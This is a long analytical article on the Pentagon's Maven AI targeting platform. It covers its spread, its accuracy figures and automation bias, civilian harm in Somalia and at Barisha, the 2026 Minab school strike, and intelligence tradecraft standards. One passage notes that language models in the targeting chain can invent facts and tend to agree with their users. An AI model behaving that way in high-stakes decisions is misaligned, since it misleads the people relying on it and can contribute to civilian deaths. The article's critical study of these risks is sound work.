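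NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025, and by March 2026 every US combatant command had the platform, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. That month Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told Pentagon leaders that Maven would become a programme of record, which brings stable, long-term funding, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), based on a Reuters story. The Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands in October, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data and was gaining new uses in logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

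Tom's Hardware reported that Maven had more than 20,000 active users in March 2026, four times the figure of two years earlier. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that by September a Pentagon official was citing more than 100,000 personnel. These totals may measure different things, since a Palantir executive told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users. They also don't show how many people work with automated detection, because someone who uses Maven only to look up supplies still counts as a user.

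### Between a detection and an approved target

The platform draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Tom's Hardware describes a display in which yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that must not be struck. Another function suggests which aircraft, gun or other weapon to use against each target.

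*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform, describes the work that follows a detection. Suppose a satellite photographs a field where a launcher is parked. An algorithm highlights the image, and an intelligence analyst reviews it and decides whether the object is a launcher. Staff establish its exact location, check that it is a lawful and valid target, and rank it against others. They match it with a unit that can fire on it, and the platform carries the request up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, analysts examine new images for damage and can store their assessment in the same system.

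Without Maven, staff do these steps by hand in separate systems, and each transfer takes time and risks an error in copying a coordinate. Maven also lets users choose which algorithms to run and limits what each person sees by role and security clearance.

In reporting from 2023 and 2024, Manson found that the people building the platform counted six points in the decision cycle where a human took part. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of them, though at one of those three a person remained as a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike. US military leaders often promise that there will always be a human in the loop, but the policy, as Manson points out, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which supervision could satisfy.

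The person who approves a strike therefore depends on earlier judgments by software and colleagues. A commander sees a launcher with coordinates, a recommended weapon and a record of approvals, but may never see how doubtful the original image was. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. That leaves open how much evidence those people examine before they approve.

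### The first users in Somalia

In December 2017, Project Maven took its algorithms to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that the monitoring group Airwars published with The Intercept. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would cause less trouble, and partly because the armed services had resisted the project and a team member knew a commander in the country.

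The developers had first trained their models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so domain shift should have been a smaller problem there than elsewhere. The analysts still disliked the software and soon stopped using it. It assessed each video frame separately and might detect a person in one frame and miss them in the next, so its markings flickered on and off. It also marked everything it could recognise, whether or not anyone cared about it.

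The project then sent someone who understood the work of watching drone video. This person helped with the analysts' ordinary tasks, encouraged them to try the algorithms again and adjusted the display with them. One question was whether to mark a person in the video with an outlined box or a solid blob. A blob could hide an object on the person's shoulder, which the analysts needed to see in case it was a weapon. This agrees with Dorton's interviews, in which people trusted tools more when users had helped develop them.

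Opinion began to shift when the software spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even the person sent to promote Maven had not expected it to work. The episode showed that the software could detect something analysts had missed, but one success is not enough to judge how often it missed people or mistook bushes for them. Manson adds that the technology remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

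### Scarlet Dragon

The 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises around the world, turned Maven into a targeting tool through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one of the exercises.

The corps and its contractors worked in cycles of about 90 days. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work for the corps, set goals, and developers changed the software to meet them and tested it. Soldiers then used it in an exercise, which quickly showed whether the changes had helped. The exercises began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. At least 21 software and AI companies took part, sometimes competing on the same task, and a separate contractor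 ran continuous tests. Engineers worked beside the soldiers, taught them the system and noted which features the soldiers found useful or frustrating. Some also went with the corps on deployments abroad.

Soldiers were sceptical of the early software. One said, "This s--- don't work." Probasco reports that experience overcame this scepticism, and that soldiers later developed a more informed scepticism. When operators noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate, they disabled it. On another occasion, soldiers saw that changing weather had degraded an algorithm that still worked, and they helped the developers improve it for a wider range of conditions.

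Disabling a detector when it begins to fail is close to what Lee and See mean by temporal specificity, the adjustment of trust as conditions change. It is a better sign of calibrated trust than increased use, which could come from orders or habit. The exercises made this easier to learn because someone at an exercise knows where the practice targets are. Soldiers can therefore find out within hours what the software missed, whereas in war they may never find out. Exercise opponents may also use fewer decoys than a real enemy, and Probasco does not report how well the soldiers recognised deception.

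The best-known result of Scarlet Dragon is a smaller targeting staff. Probasco writes that the corps showed it could match the performance of the American time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps needed about 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

Probasco does not describe the test behind this comparison or define "performance". Michael Kurilla, the general who oversaw the programme, judged its progress by targeting efficiency, so "performance" probably meant how many targets the cell could process or how long it took. A small cell could match a large one on either measure and still make more mistakes. The 20 people also had help from engineers at many companies, who seem to be left out of the total. They worked in exercises, while the Iraq cell worked in a war. The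 comparison is good evidence that Maven saves a great deal of staff work, but it does not show that 20 people can check evidence as carefully as 2,000.

### Accuracy and the number of real targets

According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven was correct about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. Manson's book reports similar results for the first generation of models. They correctly detected less than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

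The 60 and 84 per cent figures describe an earlier version of the system. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, and the corps was already replacing and retraining algorithms every few months. But newer public figures mostly describe speed and volume, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency lists objectives for Maven without test results to compare with the earlier figures.

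Like "accurate" in Simpson's account of the Air Force program, "correct" could describe either the detection rate or the precision. An invented search shows how much the two can differ. The search area contains 10,000 image tiles, 20 of which show a launcher. The detector raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the 9,980 empty tiles. It detects 90 per cent of the launchers in good conditions and 30 per cent in bad conditions.

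| | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers detected | 18 | 6 |
| Launchers missed | 2 | 14 |
| False alarms | about 200 | about 200 |
| Total alerts | about 218 | about 206 |
| Share of alerts that are right | about 8% | about 3% |

The detector finds a third as many launchers, but the list of alerts shrinks by only 12, so an analyst cannot see the change from the length of the list. Checking the alerts reveals it slowly, because among 50 alerts the analyst would expect about four real launchers in good conditions and one or two in bad ones, and chance could easily produce either result on a given day. The soldiers who disabled failing algorithms therefore had a difficult task, unless they also had test results or knew that the weather had changed. In practice, bad weather might also raise the false alarm rate, which would make the list longer but less useful.

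On the same numbers, a team with too many images might still want a detector that is less accurate than its analysts. Suppose that the analysts recognise 84 per cent of the launchers they look at but have time for only 1,000 tiles. If they choose tiles at random, those will contain two launchers on average, and the analysts will find fewer than two. If they examine only the detector's alerts, they will find about 15 launchers in good conditions and about five in bad conditions, after looking at just over 200 tiles. The actual advantage would be smaller, because real analysts know where launchers tend to hide, but even a poor detector can help provided that nobody treats the unmarked tiles as empty.

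It becomes dangerous when people skip the checking. In the example, someone who approved every alert in good conditions would send forward about 200 patches of empty ground along with the 18 launchers.

### Five thousand targets a day

Before the military added language models, Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day. With models including Anthropic's Claude, it could process 5,000, according to Manson's account in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). The increase came in the steps that find and locate a target before anyone authorises a strike. *Point, click, destroy* cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency for the fivefold gain, and describes it as an ability to identify and hit 5,000 targets a day.

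The war with Iran suggests that 5,000 is a capacity and that actual strikes were far fewer. US Central Command reported hitting 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Manson put the total at about 12,000 by early April 2026, less than six weeks into the campaign, or roughly 300 a day. Manson had separate reporting that the command was using Maven, but cautioned that the number of strikes was not necessarily a result of AI. Claims about Maven also use different units. Vice Admiral Whitworth spoke of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, while Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped for 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. None of these figures shows how many recommendations were right.

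Reviewing each target becomes harder as the number of targets grows, even if the software is no less accurate. If the number grows fivefold and the staff does not grow, reviewers have a fifth of the time for each target. The evidence may also be harder to check, since a language model's summary may draw on several reports that the reviewer would have to open and read.

Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but was won over, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little information about why the machine had flagged them. Manson argues that the process has become so fast that people are quietly losing the ability to verify its output. Manson adds that the military knows language models can invent facts and tend to agree with their users, but does not yet have adequate fixes.

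This looks like automation bias, but that isn't proven because Manson does not say whether any of the accepted targets were wrong. If analysts had already reviewed each target carefully, the targeter might have had good reason to approve nearly all of them. But a targeter who cannot see the reasons for a recommendation cannot tell whether the list was checked carefully. Lee and See found that trust with a single basis is fragile, and this targeter's trust seems to have been based only on the system's past performance.

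The targeter and the Scarlet Dragon operators moved from doubt to regular use. The operators kept looking for signs of failure and had developers available to explain them, while the targeter had only a button to press and a queue to work through. One person's habit is not enough to establish how common this is among Maven's users. A survey of how often they reject its recommendations would be more useful than more anecdotes. A rejection rate near zero would be worrying if the system produces a substantial number of false alarms.

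### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

The vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. He told the US broadcaster NPR that they had bought coffee and pumpkin seeds on the way and that he did not know what was happening when the helicopters fired. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

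Maven had found something that people had overlooked, as it had when it impressed the analysts in Somalia. In a test of the detector, this would count as a success because there was a vehicle. The detection could not establish who was inside or whether they threatened the soldiers at the compound. Someone had to judge that from other evidence, at night and during a raid.

It is hard to say how much the software contributed to the mistake, because the published account leaves out what the commander saw on the screen, whether the system labelled the vehicle as hostile, and what other information the commander had. A human observer might have noticed the same vehicle a minute later, with the same result. But the detection did bring the vehicle to the attention of a commander who could order an attack. An accurate detector can increase the number of decisions commanders make about whether to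 attack, including those for which nobody has enough evidence.

Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, seven years later. Barakat and the journalists who pursued his case did not know the software had been used, so they could not have asked what it had displayed.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi also compared US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived in December 2017. Airwars compiles reports of civilian harm from each alleged strike, and its death counts are minimums. Bot Mutiny's summary gives the figures for the two years on either side of that date.

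| | Two years before Maven | Two years after Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, rising by 54. The average was about 0.39 deaths per strike before Maven and 0.52 afterwards. At the earlier rate, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the additional deaths. The other 19 reflect the higher number of deaths per strike.

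The change in the share of harmful strikes is less certain. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31). This is a rise of about 6 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 17, so chance alone could explain it.

Policy changes are a strong alternative explanation for the increase in strikes. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. The Intercept (2020) explains that this removed rules requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the administration lowered the threshold for strikes and let lower-ranking commanders approve them. Each of these changes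 could have led to more strikes and more deaths without any new software. In the investigation, Shabibi acknowledges the policy changes and also mentions wider use of private contractors.

The timing makes the two causes hard to separate. The period before Maven includes about 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new ones, while the new rules applied throughout the period after it. A better test would compare the nine months when the new rules applied without Maven with the months that followed. The published totals do not divide the strikes that way, and nine months might contain too few strikes for a firm answer.

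US strikes in Somalia fell by about three-quarters under Joe Biden, while Maven was spreading through the US commands. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* gives 219 strikes in Trump's first term and 51 under Biden. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts 48 under Biden and at least 207 in Trump's second term. If the software alone had driven the number of strikes, the number should not have fallen under Biden. Decisions by presidents and commanders, along with events such as the 2025 offensive against the Islamic State in northern Somalia, fit the pattern better.

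Maven may still have contributed to the harm. A president who wants more strikes needs more targets, and finding targets faster was one of the project's aims. Loose rules and fast detection could each have made the other more harmful. The comparison by presidency also covers only the number of strikes, so it leaves open whether Maven affected the harm done by each one.

Under the loosened rules, a US task force in Somalia killed a woman and a child after mistaking them for an adult man, according to Pulitzer Center (2023), which attributes the strike partly to Americans misreading what they saw. A senior Somali security official had told a reporter for The Nation's *Death From Above* that there was "not enough intelligence to justify kinetic strikes". A detector can find people on a road in such a place, but it cannot determine who they are.

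Even the number of civilian deaths is disputed. Africa Command, which runs US operations in Somalia, once said that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had not killed any civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reported this alongside Amnesty International's allegation of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes. The command later confirmed some deaths. For the whole campaign since 2007, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths and lists five that US forces have confirmed. Airwars relies largely on local reports, which may contain errors, while the military's looser standards may have led it to count some dead civilians as fighters.

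Reported civilian harm did not visibly fall after Maven arrived, although one might have hoped for a fall if AI made targeting much more precise. The figures cannot show that Maven caused the rise. The investigation calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI.

### The military's case for Maven

The strongest evidence for Maven concerns labour and time. Stanley said while demonstrating the platform in March 2026 that the same work had once "literally" taken hours. According to Probasco, Army units that coordinate artillery would not have easy access to satellite data without Maven. A unit that needs hours to pass a target between separate systems may find that an enemy's mobile launcher has gone, however accurate its analysts are. Faster detection can also protect troops, as it might have done if the person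 in the Somali bushes had been about to attack.

Supporters also expect Maven to reduce mistakes. Kurilla credited the platform's digital tools with making targeting teams faster and more precise, and Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. People make serious errors with older methods, as they did in Somalia. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, which is one reason former officials blame people for the strike on the school. But human error does not show that people make fewer mistakes when they use Maven, and Shabibi found no evidence that its introduction reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

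Manson also heard from people who think the platform could increase accountability, because Maven tags every piece of data and an investigator could trace a target from the strike back to the image that first suggested it. If these records are complete, the Pentagon could use them to compare strikes that began with an automated detection to other strikes under the same rules. Outsiders have had less information each year. Long War Journal notes that Africa Command no longer provides complete information after its strikes in Somalia, and sometimes leaves out both the location and any assessment of casualties.

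## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. One was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times.

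The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so nearly everything known about the decision comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. The officials agree that the military's records wrongly described the school as part of a naval base, but disagree about how much the software contributed to the mistake.

### The morning of the strike

The school building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The authorities fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families.

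The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and the school's staff phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. One father fetched his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was coming. Ten minutes after leaving, he heard the explosions. Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed.

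The evidence strongly suggests that the United States hit the school, although President Donald Trump blamed Iran in March and said in the summer, "I don't think it was us." A video from an Iranian news agency showed a cruise missile hitting the naval base while smoke rose from the direction of the school. The investigative group Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was using in the war, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report*. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the military's own damage assessment had pointed to the United States within a week.

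### Counts of the dead

Published death tolls range from 108 to 182.

| Origin of the figure | Total deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab hospital doctors, evening of 28 February | at least 108 | not given |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, early March | not given | 150 |
| Iranian state media, as the Associated Press reported it | 168 | not given |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported it | 182 | 168 |
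| US senators' letter, July | at least 175 | about 120 |
| Airwars, by July | 157 to 168 | at least 123 |

The doctors warned that their figure was probably too low because the explosion had left many remains unrecognisable. Some later figures differ because of confusion over what 168 covers. Some reports give it as the total, while others give it as the number of children and add 14 adults.

The letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) and several American news reports use the figure of 175, but Spreading Justice's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths* attributes it to Iranian officials. Its repetition in American sources is therefore not independent confirmation.

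Outsiders could not easily check Iran's figures. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, and families feared punishment for speaking. The government also used the dead in its propaganda and published no list of names. UN investigators nevertheless found its numbers credible at first, according to Just Security.

Airwars has the firmest figure because it spent months identifying victims from public information. It named 157 people, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger and 34 were adults. The adults included 26 school staff and five parents. The upper limit of its estimate matches Iran's total of 168.

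### An outdated record

US intelligence had correctly classified the site as military at first, but failed to update the record as the site changed. Satellite images showed new walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation. The school also had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

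At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst used a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody updated its entry. A US official told the Associated Press that the staff who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

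The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, is years late in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB. The fault at Minab was already familiar from Syria, where some of the target data were 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s.

This kind of error is easy to overlook because buildings don't move. Analysts expect a report on a mobile launcher to go out of date within the hour, but when they find a building exactly where the database puts it, they may assume the rest of the entry is also right.

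Such errors are almost certain when a military strikes thousands of targets. If only 0.1 per cent of target records were wrong, a list of 1,000 targets would contain one wrong target on average. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. At the same rate, about 13 of those would be wrong. A military working at this scale needs a way to find the bad records before it fires.

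### The check that nobody made

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had a team whose job was to reduce civilian deaths. The Public's Radio reported that such teams help commanders confirm that targets are military and help compile the lists of schools, hospitals and religious sites that forces must not strike. Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made deep cuts to this work. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and Bloomberg's sources said that no one on the team reviewed the Minab site.

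Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, told senators that the other nine were still working to reduce civilian casualties but were now "integrated into other capacities". He added that dozens or even hundreds of people were involved in the issue. This may be true, but it does not address the report that nobody from the team examined this target.

It is unclear whether a full team would have found the school. Ten people reviewing 1,000 targets would have had only days to examine 100 each, and they might have started from the same database. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said the cuts had stopped that office from updating the no-strike lists, but also that everyone already knew the lists were out of date. Still, these specialists would have been looking for civilians at a site the other reviewers believed was a naval base, and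 an internet search might have been enough to find the school.

The command had other ways to catch the error. Under US doctrine, a commander can request target vetting, an optional check of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether anyone requested it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Albergotti reported that reviewers who noticed something odd could also have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has said publicly whether they did. If the software was available and they did not use it, the strike involved too little reliance on automation as well as too much.

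Time was short because diplomatic talks had collapsed just before the attack and the administration wanted an overwhelming first strike. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. A single team working around the clock for four days would have had less than six minutes per target. Several teams working in parallel would have had longer, but the published accounts do not give the number of reviewers.

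Cohen's sources described a more deliberate failure. They said the databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". But Bloomberg's sources said that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout the review. Both accounts could be true if only senior commanders saw the warnings and the staff below them saw just the classification, or if the warnings covered large groups of records and nobody connected them with this site's record.

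### What staff expected Maven to check

In one of the first detailed accounts, former military officials told Albergotti in March 2026 that people, rather than software, were to blame, because the compound would have come from a target list that analysts had compiled over decades. Officials told the New York Times the same month that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime".

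Other reports gave AI a larger part in the opening attack. The Decoder states that Claude, Anthropic's language model, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This need not contradict Albergotti's account. Klare describes how commanders could use the combined system to list targets by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Software that selects and ranks entries from an old database can be said to "generate" targets even though people wrote every entry. If the system worked this way, it would have moved the Minab record up a list without being the source of the mistake.

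According to Bloomberg's September investigation, officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry said that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on AI, and on Maven in particular, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times quotes Palantir as replying that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

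Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, went further in a television interview in October, saying that "the Bloomberg reporting is wrong" and "the likely cause is human error", though he advised waiting for the final investigation. Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* adds that the company had since built AI agents to double-check more of the targeting work. The new tools suggest that Maven had not been checking this work adequately before, but they do not prove that it was defective, since a company may well improve a product after an accident it did not cause.

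Most of Palantir's position is compatible with Bloomberg's reporting, because Maven could have done everything its designers intended while staff relied on it for something it wasn't designed to do. Former officials similarly told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

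The dispute over blame then depends on why the staff believed this. Elsewhere in the same CBS News interview (*Transcript*, 2026), Sankar compared AI in general to a car, saying that a defect is the maker's problem but a driver who steers into a neighbour's house is responsible for the damage. By that standard, Central Command misused Maven if Palantir had clearly told users that the system did not check the age of records. If the training or the display led them to think that a target on the screen had passed such a check, Palantir shares the blame. The public has not seen the training material or the display.

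Iran blames both the companies and the US government. Its representative told the UN Security Council in November that American forces had used Maven and Claude to identify targets and supply coordinates, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026). He cited published reports, so the speech is not independent evidence of what the software did. A UN-backed fact-finding mission focused on the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe that it had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd.

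### When no warning appears

If Bloomberg's sources are right, the automation bias at Central Command was an error of omission. People, not Maven, had written the wrong label, and the staff took the lack of a warning from the system as a sign that the label was correct.

A lack of warnings is informative only if the software checks for the problem. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 target records are out of date. If the software flags 45 of them, only about one in 190 unflagged records is out of date, and a reviewer who sees no flag has good reason to feel reassured. If the software does not check the age of records, one in 20 unflagged records is out of date, but the reviewer sees the same clean entry.

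Someone looking at the whole list might notice the difference. Staff who expected dozens of warnings about old records and received none would have had reason to ask whether the check was running. The difference is harder to notice when many people each see a few targets and everyone is hurrying to finish.

Lee and See's idea of functional specificity describes the problem well. The staff may have had good grounds to trust Maven to compile intelligence quickly. They were wrong to also trust it on whether the intelligence was true, and a long record of success at the first task would not have revealed this mistake.

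### Why human approval did not correct the error

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, legal advisers and commanders reviewed the target, and a person made the final decision. Their involvement did not help much, because the reviewers appear to have started from the same false premise.

If five reviewers work independently and each has an even chance of noticing that a record is wrong, all five will miss the error about 3 per cent of the time. If they all consult only the same database, five reviews are hardly better than one. Their agreement then makes people more confident but provides no new evidence, as with two sensors that the same decoy can fool. Each approval may also make the next reviewer less careful.

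The reviewers also answered different questions. A lawyer asks whether the law permits an attack on a Guard facility, and a targeting officer asks which weapon would destroy it. If the building is actually a school, both can answer correctly and still approve the strike. A rule protecting schools was in place, but nobody with the power to apply it knew that the building was a school. Military experts told Albergotti that the building would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as one.

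Responsibility for checking the premise was also divided among several organizations. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the outdated data, Central Command turned them into coordinates, and Palantir says the quality of the data was not its concern. But Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Bryant similarly told The Intercept that an image from another agency is only a starting point, and that a targeting officer should look for other intelligence and establish who is at the site as close to the time of the strike as possible.

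A human decision works as a safeguard only if the person making it has some evidence from outside the record under review and enough time to look at it. A recent satellite photograph beside the old one would have provided that evidence. The published accounts give little sign that the person who approved the Minab strike had either such evidence or the time to consider it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

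People had accepted wrong military classifications before, with fatal results. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

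The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. The Tornado's identification transponder did not answer the battery's signal, and the battery lacked some of its communications equipment, which limited what the crew could learn from other units. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

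Because there were few real threats, false alarms were more likely to be fatal. The US Defense Science Board later counted nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft during the main fighting. Even a tiny false alarm rate could therefore produce as many false alarms as correct warnings.

At Minab, as in Kuwait, people had the authority to reject a classification and did not, but the cases differ in most other ways. The Patriot's software produced the wrong classification of the Tornado, while people had entered the one for the school years earlier. The Patriot crew also believed that a missile was coming towards them and that waiting could kill them. The building in Minab could not move, and leaving it off the first day's list would have done the military very little harm. The Tornado's crew might have lived if the Patriot's operators had been able to see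 more of the air picture. The information missing at Minab was on the internet and in another American database.

### The unpublished investigation

Hegseth announced on 13 March that an officer from outside Central Command would investigate. The officer submitted a report in April, but the command kept it, saying the failures went back years and needed further examination. Sources told Cohen that the command also had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage.

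In October sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. It was still unreleased in late November, according to Banner and Backbone's *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate*. In early December Congress was still negotiating a defence bill with draft clauses that would force the report's disclosure. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

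Until the report is public, nobody outside the government can tell what Maven displayed for the Minab site, whether the entry carried a date or a warning, or how long anyone spent on it. It is also unclear how many of the staff expected the software to catch old records. A general assumption at the command that it would do so could explain why so many reviewers did not change the classification, but if only two or three people believed this, it may have made no difference to the outcome.

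It is even harder to know whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The outdated record existed before the platform did, and a planner working from a paper list could have sent a missile to the same building. But without software to assemble and rank targets, the command might not have been able to prepare 1,000 of them in a few days. With a shorter list, it might have left the base at Minab for later, when someone had time to look at a new photograph. Maven's data tags could help settle this if they show when the site entered the list and who opened its file.

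## Machine-written reports and the standards analysts must meet

A written assessment from a US intelligence agency has to explain much more than an entry in a target database, which can give a building's function without explaining how anyone knows it. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 sets the standards for these assessments. It grew out of American agencies' faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Congress responded in 2004 with a law that assigned responsibility for the quality of analysis, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007, according to McMahon (2024) in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*.

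The directive requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards of tradecraft, meaning the way analysts work and write. Four of them matter most when software has done some of the writing:

- Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods.
- They must express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgments.
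- They must separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments.
- They must analyse alternatives, which means systematically evaluating other hypotheses that could explain the same events.

### Why an accurate report can be hard to sign

Suppose a language model processes 200 reports and predicts that an enemy missile brigade will leave its barracks within two days. Even if the prediction is correct, the analyst who has to sign the assessment cannot tell the commander whether it is based on an intercepted order, a picture of fuel trucks, or the fact that the brigade moved at the same time last year. Each would justify a different degree of confidence. If an agency withdraws one of the 200 reports that evening, the analyst does not know whether the prediction still holds.

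Accuracy is one of the nine standards, but nobody can confirm it on the day a report is signed. Before it can be confirmed, a reader can examine the report's sources and reasoning.

Source links also determine how much work the tool saves. If each sentence a model writes has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, only about 36 per cent of 20-sentence reports will contain no errors. An analyst with a link from each sentence to its source can check the few sentences that matter most, instead of having to research all 20 again.

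### What a language model would have to do

McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst, wrote the report during a fellowship at Harvard. It sets out what a generative AI tool would need to do to meet two of the standards: separating evidence from judgment, and analysing alternatives.

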